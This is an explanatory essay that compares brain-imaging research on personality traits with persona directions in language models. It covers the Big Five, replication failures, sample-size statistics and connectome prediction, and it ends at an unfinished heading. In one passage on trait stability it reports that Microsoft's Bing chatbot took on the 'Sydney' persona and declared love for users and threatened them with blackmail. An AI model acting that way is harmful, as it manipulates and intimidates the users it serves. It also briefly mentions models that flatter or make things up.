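# Personality and the self in the human brain, compared with persona directions in language models

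## What would count as finding a character inside a brain or a network?

Personality is the set of lasting tendencies in thinking, feeling and acting that distinguish one person from another. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, and neuroscientists have long looked for its basis in the brain. More recently, researchers have looked for something similar in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can write as many different characters. *Persona vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes patterns of activity inside two openly available models that control traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. It calls these patterns "loosely analogous to parts of the brain" whose activity rises with a person's moods and attitudes.

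Testing that analogy requires evidence about human personality and the sense of self from scans, drugs, genes and injuries, and evidence about models from experiments that read and alter their activity. It also requires some agreement beforehand on what would count as finding a character. The remark itself raises a difficulty, because a mood comes and goes within one person, while a trait is a lasting tendency on which people differ. A brain region whose activity changes with mood may have nothing to do with the trait.

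### Traits and the Big Five

The standard description of personality uses five broad traits, called the Big Five. In *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025), extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion; agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust; conscientiousness covers organization, productivity and responsibility; neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility; and openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and sensitivity to art. Each trait is a scale, so an introvert is someone low in extraversion. Each trait also divides into narrower traits called facets.

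All of this came from studying the words people use to describe each other, not from studying brains. In the 1880s Francis Galton suggested that the differences between people that matter most in daily life will have ended up as single words, an idea psychologists now call the lexical hypothesis. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, a 1993 history of the Big Five, Goldberg describes an early test by L. L. Thurstone, who gave 60 common adjectives to 1,300 raters and had each underline the words that fitted someone they knew well. Thurstone then calculated the correlation between each pair of adjectives across the people described, and ran a factor analysis on the results.

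Factor analysis is a search for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could reproduce a large table of correlations. In the simplest case, with one factor, person *i* has a position θᵢ on it, item *j* has a loading λⱼ, and the person's expected score on the item is λⱼθᵢ. If the scores are standardized and the factor is all that two items share, the items correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Thurstone found that five factors could account for all 60 adjectives. His five differed slightly from today's because the choice of adjectives was idiosyncratic, and researchers disputed the number for decades. Raymond Cattell claimed at least a dozen factors. John Digman, who once believed in ten, later went back over the classic data sets and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's. The studies matched each other with five factors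 but not with six or more.

Today most researchers measure the traits with questionnaires. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* presents one in which people rate how much they agree with 60 short statements about themselves, such as that they are outgoing and sociable. Because some people agree with almost anything, half the statements for each trait describe its low end, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out.

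Calling someone high in a trait compares them with other people, so no scan of that person alone could show it. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) uses the example of IQ, where a score of 115 means only that someone stands one standard deviation above the population mean. Examining that person's brain would not settle whether the score is "really" 115. Similarly, Ann's answers to a personality questionnaire add up to the same total whatever anybody else writes, but calling her high in neuroticism places her above most of some population.

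### Three things called character

People use "character" to mean at least three things, and evidence about one doesn't carry over to the others. The first is a person's traits, which are what they tend to do and feel. The second is their beliefs about those traits, which may be wrong. The third is the sense of being a self, which is the experience of being someone at all. A man who shouts at waiters but thinks he is patient is wrong about his traits, but he still has a sense of being a self.

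Questionnaires record how people see themselves, and researchers treat the answers as evidence of the trait. This looks reasonable for the Big Five, since Schwaba and colleagues report that ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results. It can fail badly for narrower abilities. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 brain-imaging data sets with 2,175 participants to study reappraisal, which means rethinking a situation to change how it feels. How much people said they used reappraisal barely correlated with how much better they felt after doing it in the scanner (r = 0.05), or with how much the response fell in their amygdala, a region involved in emotion (r = 0.01). In three of the studies, people also rated how good they were at reappraisal, and those with more confidence showed slightly less reduction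 in the amygdala response. So a brain measure that matches a questionnaire may reflect what people believe about themselves, and a measure may still track what they do even if it doesn't match their answers.

### What a scanner records, and what an activation is

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of soft tissue. An ordinary MRI scan of the head shows anatomy, such as the size of a region or the thickness of the brain's outer layer. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. The scanner gives one number for each small cube of tissue, which contains a very large number of neurons. When a news story says a region "lit up", the study usually found that this signal was higher there in one condition than in another. Functional connectivity, calculated from the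 same recordings, is the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together over time. Two regions can have high functional connectivity even if no fibre directly connects them. *Personality network neuroscience* (Hilger and Markett, 2021) reports that single connections have poor to medium reliability, while the pattern over the whole brain is quite reliable.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. At a given layer, the model's internal state for a given fragment of text is a list of thousands of activations. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in activation space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in this space specifies how much to change each coordinate, such as raising one by 0.3 and lowering another by 0.1. Multiplying a state **h** entry by entry with a direction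 **v** of length one, then adding up the products, gives how far the state lies along that direction. Researchers can push the model in that direction by adding a multiple of **v** to the state while the model runs, giving **h** + α**v**. This is called steering. A persona direction is one along which a model's states differ when it does and does not show a trait. Anthropic obtained its persona vectors by taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

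### Why Ann is more anxious than Bob, and what makes Ann anxious now

Most of the comparison between brains and models depends on separating two questions that are easily confused. One is why Ann is a more anxious person than Bob, and the other is what is happening in Ann that makes her anxious at this moment. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

Suppose everyone has an alarm circuit with a strength of 10, and a person's anxiety on a given day equals that strength times the number of things they see as threats.

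| Person | Alarm circuit | Threats noticed | Anxiety | Anxiety without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| Cleo | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Bob | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose nobody can feel anxiety without a particular brain circuit, the circuit is equally strong in everyone, and some people are more anxious than others only because they notice more threats. A study that scanned a thousand such people would find no correlation between the circuit's strength and their anxiety, even though the circuit is essential, because its strength doesn't vary. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined, but with some noise in the scanner it would be close to zero.) The number of threats noticed would correlate perfectly with anxiety, and that number might depend on memory, eyesight or neighbourhood.

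A relation between two traits across people can run in the opposite direction to the relation within each person. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom and three co-authors, 2009) describes a hypothetical case in which coffee makes every person more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real brains. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of over 4,000 young people who had to press a button quickly but hold back whenever a stop signal appeared. People who were faster at stopping showed more activity in frontal and parietal regions. Within one person, though, activity in such regions was higher on the trials where stopping was slow. The effects may be small (the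 maps show correlations from 0.05 upwards), but anyone who inferred the mechanism from the differences between people would have got its sign wrong.

The reappraisal study comes close to a real case of the alarm circuit. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are reliably more active when people reappraise than when the same people just look. Sicorello and colleagues found that activity there had essentially no relation to how much relief people got from reappraising (correlations below 0.03 in 1,958 people). The task may be part of the reason. In two of the larger samples, differences between people accounted for only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in emotional ratings, which leaves little for any brain measure to explain. This may well be a general problem, because good tools for finding a shared mechanism are often poor tools for telling people apart. *Brain activation during cognitive control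 tasks differs substantially between people* (2025) compared many tasks and found that those with repeatable activation within a person also tended to produce similar activation across people (r = 0.74).

The same caution applies to the Big Five. The five factors summarize how people differ, and according to Borsboom they give no evidence about structure inside one person. Borsboom and his co-authors describe a simulation by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which every simulated person had their own internal structure, with one to four factors. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between them. Lundh's *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) reports similar variation in real people. Molenaar and Campbell analysed repeated Big Five questionnaires from single individuals and found two, three or four factors, depending on the person. A person could still have five internal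 factors that match the Big Five, but researchers would have to look for them one person at a time.

Persona vectors belong with the question about Ann now, because Anthropic found them by comparing a model showing a trait with the same model not showing it. The closest human counterpart is an experiment within one person. Much of the research on personality and the brain instead consists of brain-wide association studies, which correlate differences between people in brain structure or function with differences in a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work that extracted ten persona directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait. These labels make the distinction harder to see, because they come from differences among people even though the directions come from contrasts inside a network.

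### Realizers and four tests

A realizer is the physical or computational state or structure in virtue of which something has a given trait or self. For example, the bonds between a diamond's carbon atoms realize its hardness. With traits, it matters which fact needs a realizer. Borsboom imagines a man, John, who is one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence. His score could fall to the mean because something in his brain changed, or because everyone else improved while he stayed the same. John's rank therefore has no realizer in John alone, though his abilities and tendencies may have one. In the invented example, the alarm circuit is part of the realizer of Ann's anxiety but not part of the reason she is more anxious than Bob.

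It is still an open question whether each human trait has its own separable system in the brain. Hilger and Markett ask whether traits are "biophysical entities" in this sense, and list what researchers would have to do to show it: find stable individual differences in brain networks, match them to traits, show that different traits have distinct systems, and predict behaviour from them. They also concede that the main weakness of the usual approach is its reliance on correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign personalities to people. A comparison with language models, where intervention is easy, also needs a test of intervention.

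Four tests together give a rough measure of *definiteness*, or how far there is a clear fact about what a character is and what realizes it. The first test is location, or whether anyone can pick out an internal state or structure that goes with the trait. This can be a single spot or a direction through thousands of coordinates, provided that someone can specify it and tell it apart from its neighbours. That is difficult with brain scans, where a region can correlate with a trait merely because the whole brain does. Sicorello and colleagues found that people whose brains respond strongly in one region tend to respond strongly nearly everywhere, with an average correlation of 0.37 between regions across 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and cognitive control.

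A state or structure passes the control test if changing it changes the trait and little else. General anaesthesia stops anxiety, for example, but it fails the test because it also removes consciousness. Persona vectors have a mild form of this problem. When Anthropic steered against unwanted traits that models had already picked up in training, the traits receded, but the models also became less capable.

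A realizer passes the test of sameness if it is the same in every bearer of the trait. The stop-signal study gives some reason to doubt that realizers in human brains will pass. Mistry and colleagues split their participants into those who came to expect a stop signal more as trials passed without one, and those who came to expect it less. In half of the brain networks, activity and stopping speed were related in opposite directions in the two groups. The study covers only one task, and stopping speed isn't a personality trait, but the result shows that an average over thousands of people can describe a mechanism that many of them don't have.

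The remaining test is stability, which is whether the person or model keeps the trait across situations and over time. People pass almost by definition, since psychologists only call a tendency a trait if it lasts. Models are less certain to pass. Anthropic describes their traits as "highly fluid" and points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego named Sydney that declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. An anxious person can be calm most afternoons and still be an anxious person. Similarly, a model's behavior can vary as long as the tendency lasts from one conversation to the next.

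## Do people with different personalities have measurably different brains?

In 2010 Colin DeYoung, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues predicted which brain regions would differ in size between people high and low in each Big Five trait, based on the brain functions they expected the trait to depend on. *Testing Predictions From Personality Neuroscience* describes how they tested these predictions with MRI scans of 116 healthy adults, adjusting for age, sex and whole-brain volume. The scans supported the predictions for every trait except openness. Extraversion varied with the volume of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to process rewards. Conscientiousness varied with the volume of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control. Neuroticism varied with the volume of regions associated with threat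 and punishment, and agreeableness with the volume of regions that process other people's intentions.

The Association for Psychological Science announced the study under the headline *Brain Structure Corresponds to Personality*, with the example that conscientious people tend to have a larger lateral prefrontal cortex. Larger studies have mostly failed to find the same links. If the findings had been replicated, four traits would have come close to passing the test of location, because theory had predicted the regions in advance.

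### What happened when samples grew

*Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality* (Owens, Hyatt and colleagues, 2019) used scans from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of data on young American adults. Another team had already analysed 507 of the participants. Owens and colleagues applied the same methods to the remaining 597 and then to all 1,104, measuring the thickness, surface area, volume and folding of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In the combined sample, they found 31 clusters of points linked to neuroticism, 5 linked to extraversion, and others linked to the remaining traits. The clusters were spread across every lobe.

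Few of these results match the 2010 study. No region showed a link with extraversion or agreeableness in both halves of the sample. More conscientious people had a thicker lateral prefrontal cortex in both halves. But in the combined sample, the region also had less surface area, and its volume, which the 2010 study measured, showed no significant link with conscientiousness. The thickness result also disappeared when Owens and colleagues stopped controlling for the other four traits. They concluded that personality depends on many small effects throughout the brain rather than on one region.

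The reported effect sizes, between 0.01 and 0.02, are regression coefficients divided by the unexplained variation. They depend on the units of the questionnaire, so they can't be read as correlations. At the point in the cortex most strongly associated with neuroticism, the p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. The true correlation is probably lower, because that point was selected as the strongest in a search of the whole cortex.

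A year later Avinun, Israel and colleagues, in *Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits*, analysed scans of 1,107 students at Duke University. They first tested 15 links between traits and brain regions that a team including Owens had reported from the same Human Connectome sample. None reached even the usual threshold of p < 0.05, though about six should have if every link reflected a true correlation of just 0.05. The researchers then ran 490 tests of their own, covering the cortex, deeper structures and the fibres that connect regions. One link survived correction for the number of tests. Less conscientious students had slightly more surface area in the superior temporal gyrus, a region involved in language. This link explained 0.44 per cent of the variation, and the researchers advised caution because no earlier study had found it.

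Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, searched the published literature and found 70 studies of the Big Five and the volume of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. They pooled the studies that covered the entire brain, between 11 and 18 for each trait, including the one by Owens and colleagues. No region had a robust link with any trait, even when they left out studies with unusual methods or accounted for age, sex or scanner strength. For extraversion, the individual studies disagreed even about the direction of the effect in many regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex. An earlier meta-analysis by Lai and colleagues had found a positive link there, as the 2010 study did. Chen and Canli attribute the disagreement between the meta-analyses to a different selection of studies and to older software, which is plausible but not quite conclusive.

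Owens and colleagues found dozens of clusters, while Avinun and colleagues found almost nothing in a sample of the same size. How Owens and colleagues searched explains part of the difference. They ran 40 searches, one for each combination of five traits, four measures and two hemispheres, and corrected for multiple testing within each search but not across all 40, so chance alone would produce a cluster in about two of them. They also built clusters from points that passed a lenient threshold of p < 0.05. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, they found fewer and smaller clusters, though in broadly similar places.

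Another problem, which Avinun and colleagues point out, is that only 4 per cent of the Human Connectome participants have no relative in the sample. Twins and siblings tend to have similar brains and similar personalities, so the 1,104 participants provide less evidence than 1,104 unrelated people would, and a test that treats them as unrelated will make the results look more certain than they are. The meta-analysis covered only volume, because there were too few studies of thickness and area to pool, and only 5 of the 31 neuroticism clusters concerned volume.

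Even without any of these problems, two studies of this size would often disagree. A sample of 1,100 has only about a 38 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.05. All three results make sense if some of the links are real but tiny and their reported locations are mostly noise. Positive findings still appear. Lewis, Dickie and colleagues (2018) studied 578 older people and reported, in *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions*, links with conscientiousness across much of the cortex. They also remarked that few studies in this literature replicate earlier ones.

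### Fifty thousand scans

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on sample size, though it didn't measure the Big Five. The study used three of the largest collections of brain scans, with about 50,000 people in total. Its main analysis covered 3,928 American children aged nine or ten who had kept still enough in the scanner. It correlated the thickness of the cortex and the functional connectivity between regions with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background, which gave about 11 million correlations.

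The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. The top 1 per cent were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16. Marek and colleagues then drew random subsamples to imitate independent laboratories studying the same question. With 25 people, about typical for a brain-imaging study, the 99 per cent interval around a correlation was plus or minus 0.52, so two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions. Of the links that were significant in one sample, about 5 per cent were significant again in a second sample of the same size when each sample had fewer than 500 people, and 25 per cent when each had 1,964.

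Cognitive tests had stronger links to the brain than mental health questionnaires did. This suggests that personality may also have weaker links, since researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires too, but this evidence is indirect. The direct evidence on the Big Five still comes from Owens, Avinun, Chen and their colleagues, who found effects that look about as small.

### Why small studies report large effects

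The number of people a study needs depends on how strong the true correlation is. For a correlation *r*, the usual formula is

N = ((Z_α + Z_β) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Z_α depends on the threshold for significance, and is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent. Z_β depends on power, the chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. If *r* is 0.1, C is 0.1003, and the formula gives a sample of 783 people. For small correlations C is almost equal to *r*, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the required sample.

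| True correlation | People needed | Where it falls in the results of Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 304 | Largest to replicate |
| 0.10 | 783 | Within the top 1 per cent |
| 0.06 | 2,180 | Edge of the top 1 per cent |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | Just below the top 1 per cent |
| 0.01 | 78,500 | Median |

These figures are for a single test. A study that searches the whole brain needs more people because it has to use a stricter threshold. Marek and colleagues estimate that such a study needs 9,500 people to detect correlations of 0.06.

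Small studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 25 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.1 and many laboratories each scan 25 people, about 8 per cent of them will get a significant result. All of those results will be at least about four times the true size, and roughly a tenth will have the wrong sign. If journals prefer significant results, these are the ones readers see. Larger samples reduce the problem slowly. Marek and colleagues found that with 1,000 people, half of the significant links were still at least double their true size.

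The 2010 study had 116 people, so a correlation had to be about 0.18 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.1 would have reached significance only about one time in five. The study's findings may be real, but the correlations it detected were almost certainly larger than the true ones.

### Nine links from nine hundred tests

In *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, Nikola Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce nine links between personality and brain networks that Gao and colleagues had reported in a 2013 study of 71 people. Gao and colleagues had divided the brain into 90 regions, treated two regions as connected if their functional connectivity was strong, and calculated properties of the resulting network. One property was a region's centrality, measured by how many of the shortest routes between other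 regions pass through it. For example, they found that the amygdala was more central in people high in neuroticism.

Jajcay and colleagues scanned 84 people and found none of the nine links. For seven of the nine, the correlation was in the opposite direction.

Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Gao and colleagues tested five properties of 90 brain regions against two traits, for a total of 900 tests. They counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 1/90. This is stricter than the usual 1/20, but it still allows about one false positive in every 90 tests, or ten in 900. One of their nine links concerned the network as a whole. The other eight came from these 900 tests, and are no more than chance would produce.

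When Jajcay and colleagues applied the same procedure to their own scans, they found seven significant links, all different from the original ones. For the three traits that Gao and colleagues hadn't studied, they found 15 in 1,350 tests, or exactly one in 90. None of these links survived a standard correction for multiple tests. With 900 tests, that correction requires a p-value below 0.05/900, about 0.00006. The smallest p-value in the original study was 0.0005.

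With their sample, they had a 75 to 95 per cent chance of detecting links as strong as the published ones. But the strength of published links is often overestimated, and they had only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, even at the usual significance threshold. They say they haven't disproved a connection between personality and brain networks. An earlier paper on the same 84 people has much the same message in its title, *Personality reflection in the brain’s intrinsic functional architecture remains elusive*.

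### Can better measurement make up for smaller samples?

Scanning costs around $1,000 an hour, so requiring thousands of people in every study would shut out most laboratories. In 2025 DeYoung, Hilger and colleagues replied in *Beyond Increasing Sample Sizes* that researchers can look for larger effects instead. They agree that traditional samples were too small, and for a single planned test they now suggest at least 200 people, more than took part in the 2010 study, which DeYoung also led. But they think hundreds can be enough if researchers measure the right things well.

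DeYoung and colleagues first suggest scanning people during a task that draws on the trait, rather than at rest. They cite Marek and colleagues' own results, where cognitive ability correlated at 0.34 with activity in an attention network during a memory task. About 66 people would be enough to detect that correlation. Marek and colleagues had set the result aside because the correlation fell to 0.14 after they adjusted for how well people did on the task. DeYoung and colleagues object that this adjustment removes the effect under study, because doing well on such tasks is part of how brain activity produces cognitive ability. Their objection seems right. Adjusting for stride length would similarly hide whether long legs help people win races.

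They also recommend more reliable measures. Random error multiplies the true correlation by √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other). The connectivity scans in the children's data had a reliability of 0.48, and a personality questionnaire might have 0.8, so a true correlation of 0.1 would appear as about 0.06. Perfectly reliable scans would raise the observed correlation to 0.09 and cut the sample needed from about 2,000 people to about 1,000. Better scans would do little for studies of brain structure, because measurements of cortical thickness already have a reliability above 0.96. Noisy scans therefore can't be the reason that Avinun and colleagues found so little.

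Another suggestion is to account for differences in how individual brains are laid out. Some people have an extra groove along the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemisphere. Standard software stretches every brain to fit one template, so it can't properly align brains that have the groove with brains that don't. The location of functions also varies relative to the folds. Hyperalignment matches brains by their patterns of activity instead of by position. Feilong and colleagues used it to predict cognitive ability from scans taken during tasks, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with measured ability. Their result also depended on combining many brain measures into one prediction, as DeYoung and colleagues recommend.

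The reply's statistical argument is convincing, but most of its examples concern cognitive ability, which is easier to study than personality because good tests measure it directly and it is fairly obvious which tasks draw on it. The example closest to personality is a study of 257 people that linked connectivity to how people remember their own lives, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.47. Tasks with rewards are a natural candidate for studying extraversion, but it is much less clear what someone should do in a scanner to reveal how conscientious they are. It is reasonable to hope that hundreds of people are enough to study the Big Five, but researchers still need to find correlations of 0.2 or more and repeat them in new samples.

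*From big associations to big practices* (Wu and Chang, 2025) proposes a different change, called normative modelling, which works like a growth chart for children. Researchers use a large reference sample to estimate the range of, say, cortical thickness at each age for each sex, and measure how far each person departs from it. They can then test whether people with extreme traits have unusual brains, even if each brain is unusual in a different place, a pattern that a group average would hide. The article is a short opinion piece with no new data on personality, and the successes it cites come from schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Detecting a correlation of 0.02 between a trait and a departure from the norm would still take almost 20,000 people, as it would for any other brain measure.

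Lucia Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this idea in *Deviation From Typical Brain Activity During Naturalistic Stimulation*. They scanned 82 people during half an hour of video that included ten minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They separated the brain recordings into 39 components, correlated each person's activity with the group average in every component, and averaged the results to score how typical that person's brain activity was. People higher in neuroticism tended to have less typical activity, as did people higher in harm avoidance, a closely related trait.

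Reducing each brain to one number avoids the problem of 900 tests. But the sample is about the same size as the one in which Gao's links failed to reproduce, and it comes from the same research group. The two samples may well share participants, since both include 48 men and have almost the same average age. With three outliers removed, only correlations above about 0.22 could reach significance, so the estimate is probably too high. Someone who dozes off or looks away would presumably also score as less typical. If the finding holds up in a new sample, it would be evidence that anxious people's brains respond less like everyone else's, but it wouldn't identify a pattern they share.

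### What the missing correlations rule out

The null results for brain structure suggest that, at least in young adults, there is probably no region whose size has a correlation as strong as 0.2 with a Big Five trait. A sample like that of Avinun and colleagues would almost certainly have revealed such a correlation, even after strict correction for 490 tests. Weaker correlations may exist, but they would be little help in predicting an individual's personality. With a correlation of 0.1, if we pick two people at random, the one with the larger region will be higher in the trait about 53 per cent of the time.

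Traits could still have a basis in the brain, with each trait depending on a great many features. Suppose a trait were the sum of 1,000 independent, equally important features of the brain. Together they would determine the trait completely, but each would correlate with it at only 0.03, and a study would need nearly 8,000 people to detect any single feature in one planned test. Some features might also be invisible to an MRI scan of anatomy, such as the chemistry of the connections between cells. Studies that look for differences between people would also miss a structure that is equally strong in everyone, like the invented alarm circuit.

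The neural basis of a trait could also differ from person to person. Wu and Chang note that people with the same trait score can have different brain patterns. Suppose that activity in some region makes half the population more anxious and the other half calmer. The correlation between that activity and anxiety across the population would be about zero, however many people researchers scanned, but repeated scans of one person on anxious and calm days could still reveal the relationship.

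## Can a person's personality be predicted from brain connectivity?

If a trait depends on thousands of small features of the brain, testing them one at a time is a poor way to find the trait's basis there. Researchers can instead combine the features by training a statistical model on some people's scans and using it to predict other people's personalities. When the features are connections between regions, this is called connectome-based prediction, after the connectome, the full map of a brain's connections.

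In *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018) tried to predict all five personality traits from the brain connectivity of 884 participants in the Human Connectome Project. They could predict only openness, and the model explained about 2 per cent of the differences between people in that trait.

### From a scan to a guess

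Each participant spent about an hour at rest in the scanner, spread over two days. Dubois and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 regions and averaged the signal within each one. They then correlated every region's activity with every other region's, which gave 360 × 359 / 2 = 64,620 correlations per person. These correlations are the features of a linear model, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to predict a trait score.

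With 64,620 weights and fewer than 900 people, ordinary regression could match every score perfectly by fitting noise, and would then fail on anyone new. Regularized regression avoids this by penalizing large weights. The simplest kind, ridge regression, chooses the weights β that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where yᵢ is person *i*'s questionnaire score and ŷᵢ is the predicted one. The larger α is, the closer the weights stay to zero. Dubois and colleagues used a method that is almost pure ridge regression, after discarding connections that had little correlation with the trait.

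They tested the model by cross-validation. They trained it on all but one of the 410 families, predicted the scores of the family they had left out, and repeated this for every family. Each person's score was therefore predicted by a model trained without data from that person or their family.

Combining many connections can predict a trait even when each connection's effect is too small to detect on its own. Suppose 100 independent connections each correlate with openness at 0.03. Detecting any one of these correlations would take about 8,700 people. The right weighted sum of all 100 would correlate with openness at √(100 × 0.03²) = 0.3, and detecting that would take only 85 people. In practice a model has to learn the weights from noisy data, so its predictions will correlate with openness at less than 0.3.

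### False successes

Cross-validation only works if the model gets no information about the test participants during training. Breaking this rule is called leakage. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced common forms of leakage to measure their effect. In one data set of several hundred young people, a correctly built model couldn't predict attention problems (r = 0.01). When the researchers chose which connections to use before setting the test participants aside, the correlation rose to 0.48.

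A model can appear to predict a trait from chance correlations if the test participants' data were used to select its connections. If none of the 64,620 connections were related to openness, about 646 would still pass a threshold of p < 0.01. Those correlations would hold for the test participants too, because their data helped to select them. Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting connections from the training data only.

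Accidentally including some people twice also inflates the results. With 20 per cent of participants duplicated, the correlation for attention problems rose by 0.28. Ignoring family structure had a much smaller effect, adding at most 0.02 in the full data sets and 0.04 in a sample made up entirely of twins. Rosenblatt and colleagues didn't test personality, but leaving out whole families, as Dubois and colleagues did, prevents relatives from inflating the results.

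Head movement is harder to deal with, because it can produce predictions that hold up in new people. Movement distorts measured connectivity, and some people reliably move more than others. In the sample of 884, movement on the first day correlated with movement on the second at 0.72. Less open people also moved more, so a model could seem to predict openness when it was actually detecting head movement. Openness was also linked to the software used to reconstruct the images, because the project changed its reconstruction method in 2013 and the people scanned before the change were, by chance, slightly less open.

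To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues removed from the trait scores whatever they could predict from movement, software version, age, sex, handedness, brain size and an intelligence test. This probably doesn't remove everything. More open people scored higher on the intelligence test, which had only 24 items, so the model's predictions of openness may still partly reflect intelligence.

### What a correlation of 0.24 amounts to

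Predicted and actual openness scores had a correlation of 0.24. Openness was also the only trait with consistent results across 36 versions of the analysis, which varied the scan day, how the data were cleaned and aligned, and the type of model. Extraversion came second, but neither it nor any other trait passed the final significance test.

Squaring 0.24 gives 0.058, so it is tempting to say that the model explained 6 per cent of the variance. The correct figure is 2.4 per cent. For predictions of new people, the explained variance is

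R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

which compares the model's errors with the errors from guessing the average, ȳ, for everyone. A correlation stays the same if all the predictions are twice as far from the average as they should be, but R² doesn't. If the predictions are right on average and their spread is *s* times that of the real scores, then R² = 2*rs* − *s*². This equals *r*² only when *s* = *r*, and it is negative when *s* is more than twice *r*. One of the simpler models that Dubois and colleagues tried for intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 and an R² of −0.023. Guessing the average would have been more accurate.

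With an R² of 0.024, the typical error in predicting openness from a brain scan is √(1 − 0.024) = 0.988 times the error from guessing the average for everyone. If openness scores, which run from 0 to 48, have a standard deviation of 6 points, an hour of scanning reduces the typical error from 6 points to 5.93. With a correlation of 0.24, if we pick two people at random, the one with the higher predicted openness is more open about 58 per cent of the time.

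Unstable scans are probably not the main reason for this. Dubois and colleagues could use a person's connectivity on one day to pick out that person's scan from the other day, among those of all 884 participants, more than 87 per cent of the time. Each brain has a recognizable pattern of connectivity, but the model could predict very little about personality from it.

### Personality and cognitive ability in the same brains

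Dubois and colleagues predicted intelligence test scores with a correlation of 0.26, barely higher than for openness, though the explained variance (4.4 per cent) was nearly twice as large. The gap between intelligence and personality is much wider for structural connections, the bundles of fibres that physically link regions. In *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025) traced these bundles in 426 unrelated people from the same project, using a type of MRI that tracks how water diffuses along fibres. When the model used all the connections, the average correlation was 0.15 for a combined cognitive score and 0.02 for the Big Five.

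Researchers haven't agreed on the best way to run such an analysis, so Rauland and colleagues ran thousands of versions, with 19 ways of dividing up the brain and several choices at every other step. The average correlation across about 123,600 results for personality was −0.003, and only 262 results were above 0.2. A team that had run only one of those 262 analyses could have published a finding that looked credible.

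They also showed how easily this happens. Models that used only one region's connections seemed to do best when the researchers picked the region by its performance on the test participants. The advantage disappeared when they selected the region using the training data instead. Predictions were slightly better for openness than for the other traits here too, but the participants came from the same project, so this is weak support for the 2018 result.

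Kraljević, Langner and colleagues (2024), in *Network and state specificity in connectivity‐based predictions of individual behavior*, tested whether choosing the right brain network, or scans taken during the right task, would improve predictions. They used data from 420 people, again from the Human Connectome Project. They predicted five measures of working memory, social understanding and emotion recognition, plus a questionnaire about satisfaction with one's relationships, rather than the Big Five. Of the 96 combinations of target, network and task they tried, only 2 had a positive average R².

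Connectivity across the whole brain predicted better than connectivity within any network activated by the tasks. This may only be because the whole-brain version had more features, with 34,716 connections compared with 1,176 in the working-memory network. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the information is in the network where one would expect it. Scans taken during a task predicted better than resting scans only for working memory, and even then the social and emotional tasks also helped.

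*The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions* (2026) tested whether neuroticism could be predicted from the strength of the brain's responses to unpleasant pictures and to a second task, rather than from connectivity. The best of 12 models had a correlation of 0.00. The researchers then tried 252 models, which also covered the facets of neuroticism and ratings by people who knew the participants. The best one predicted a facet called stress vulnerability with a correlation of 0.21, and 0.19 in 102 held-out participants. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from about zero to 0.37, so the result needs another replication.

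### Longer scans and more people

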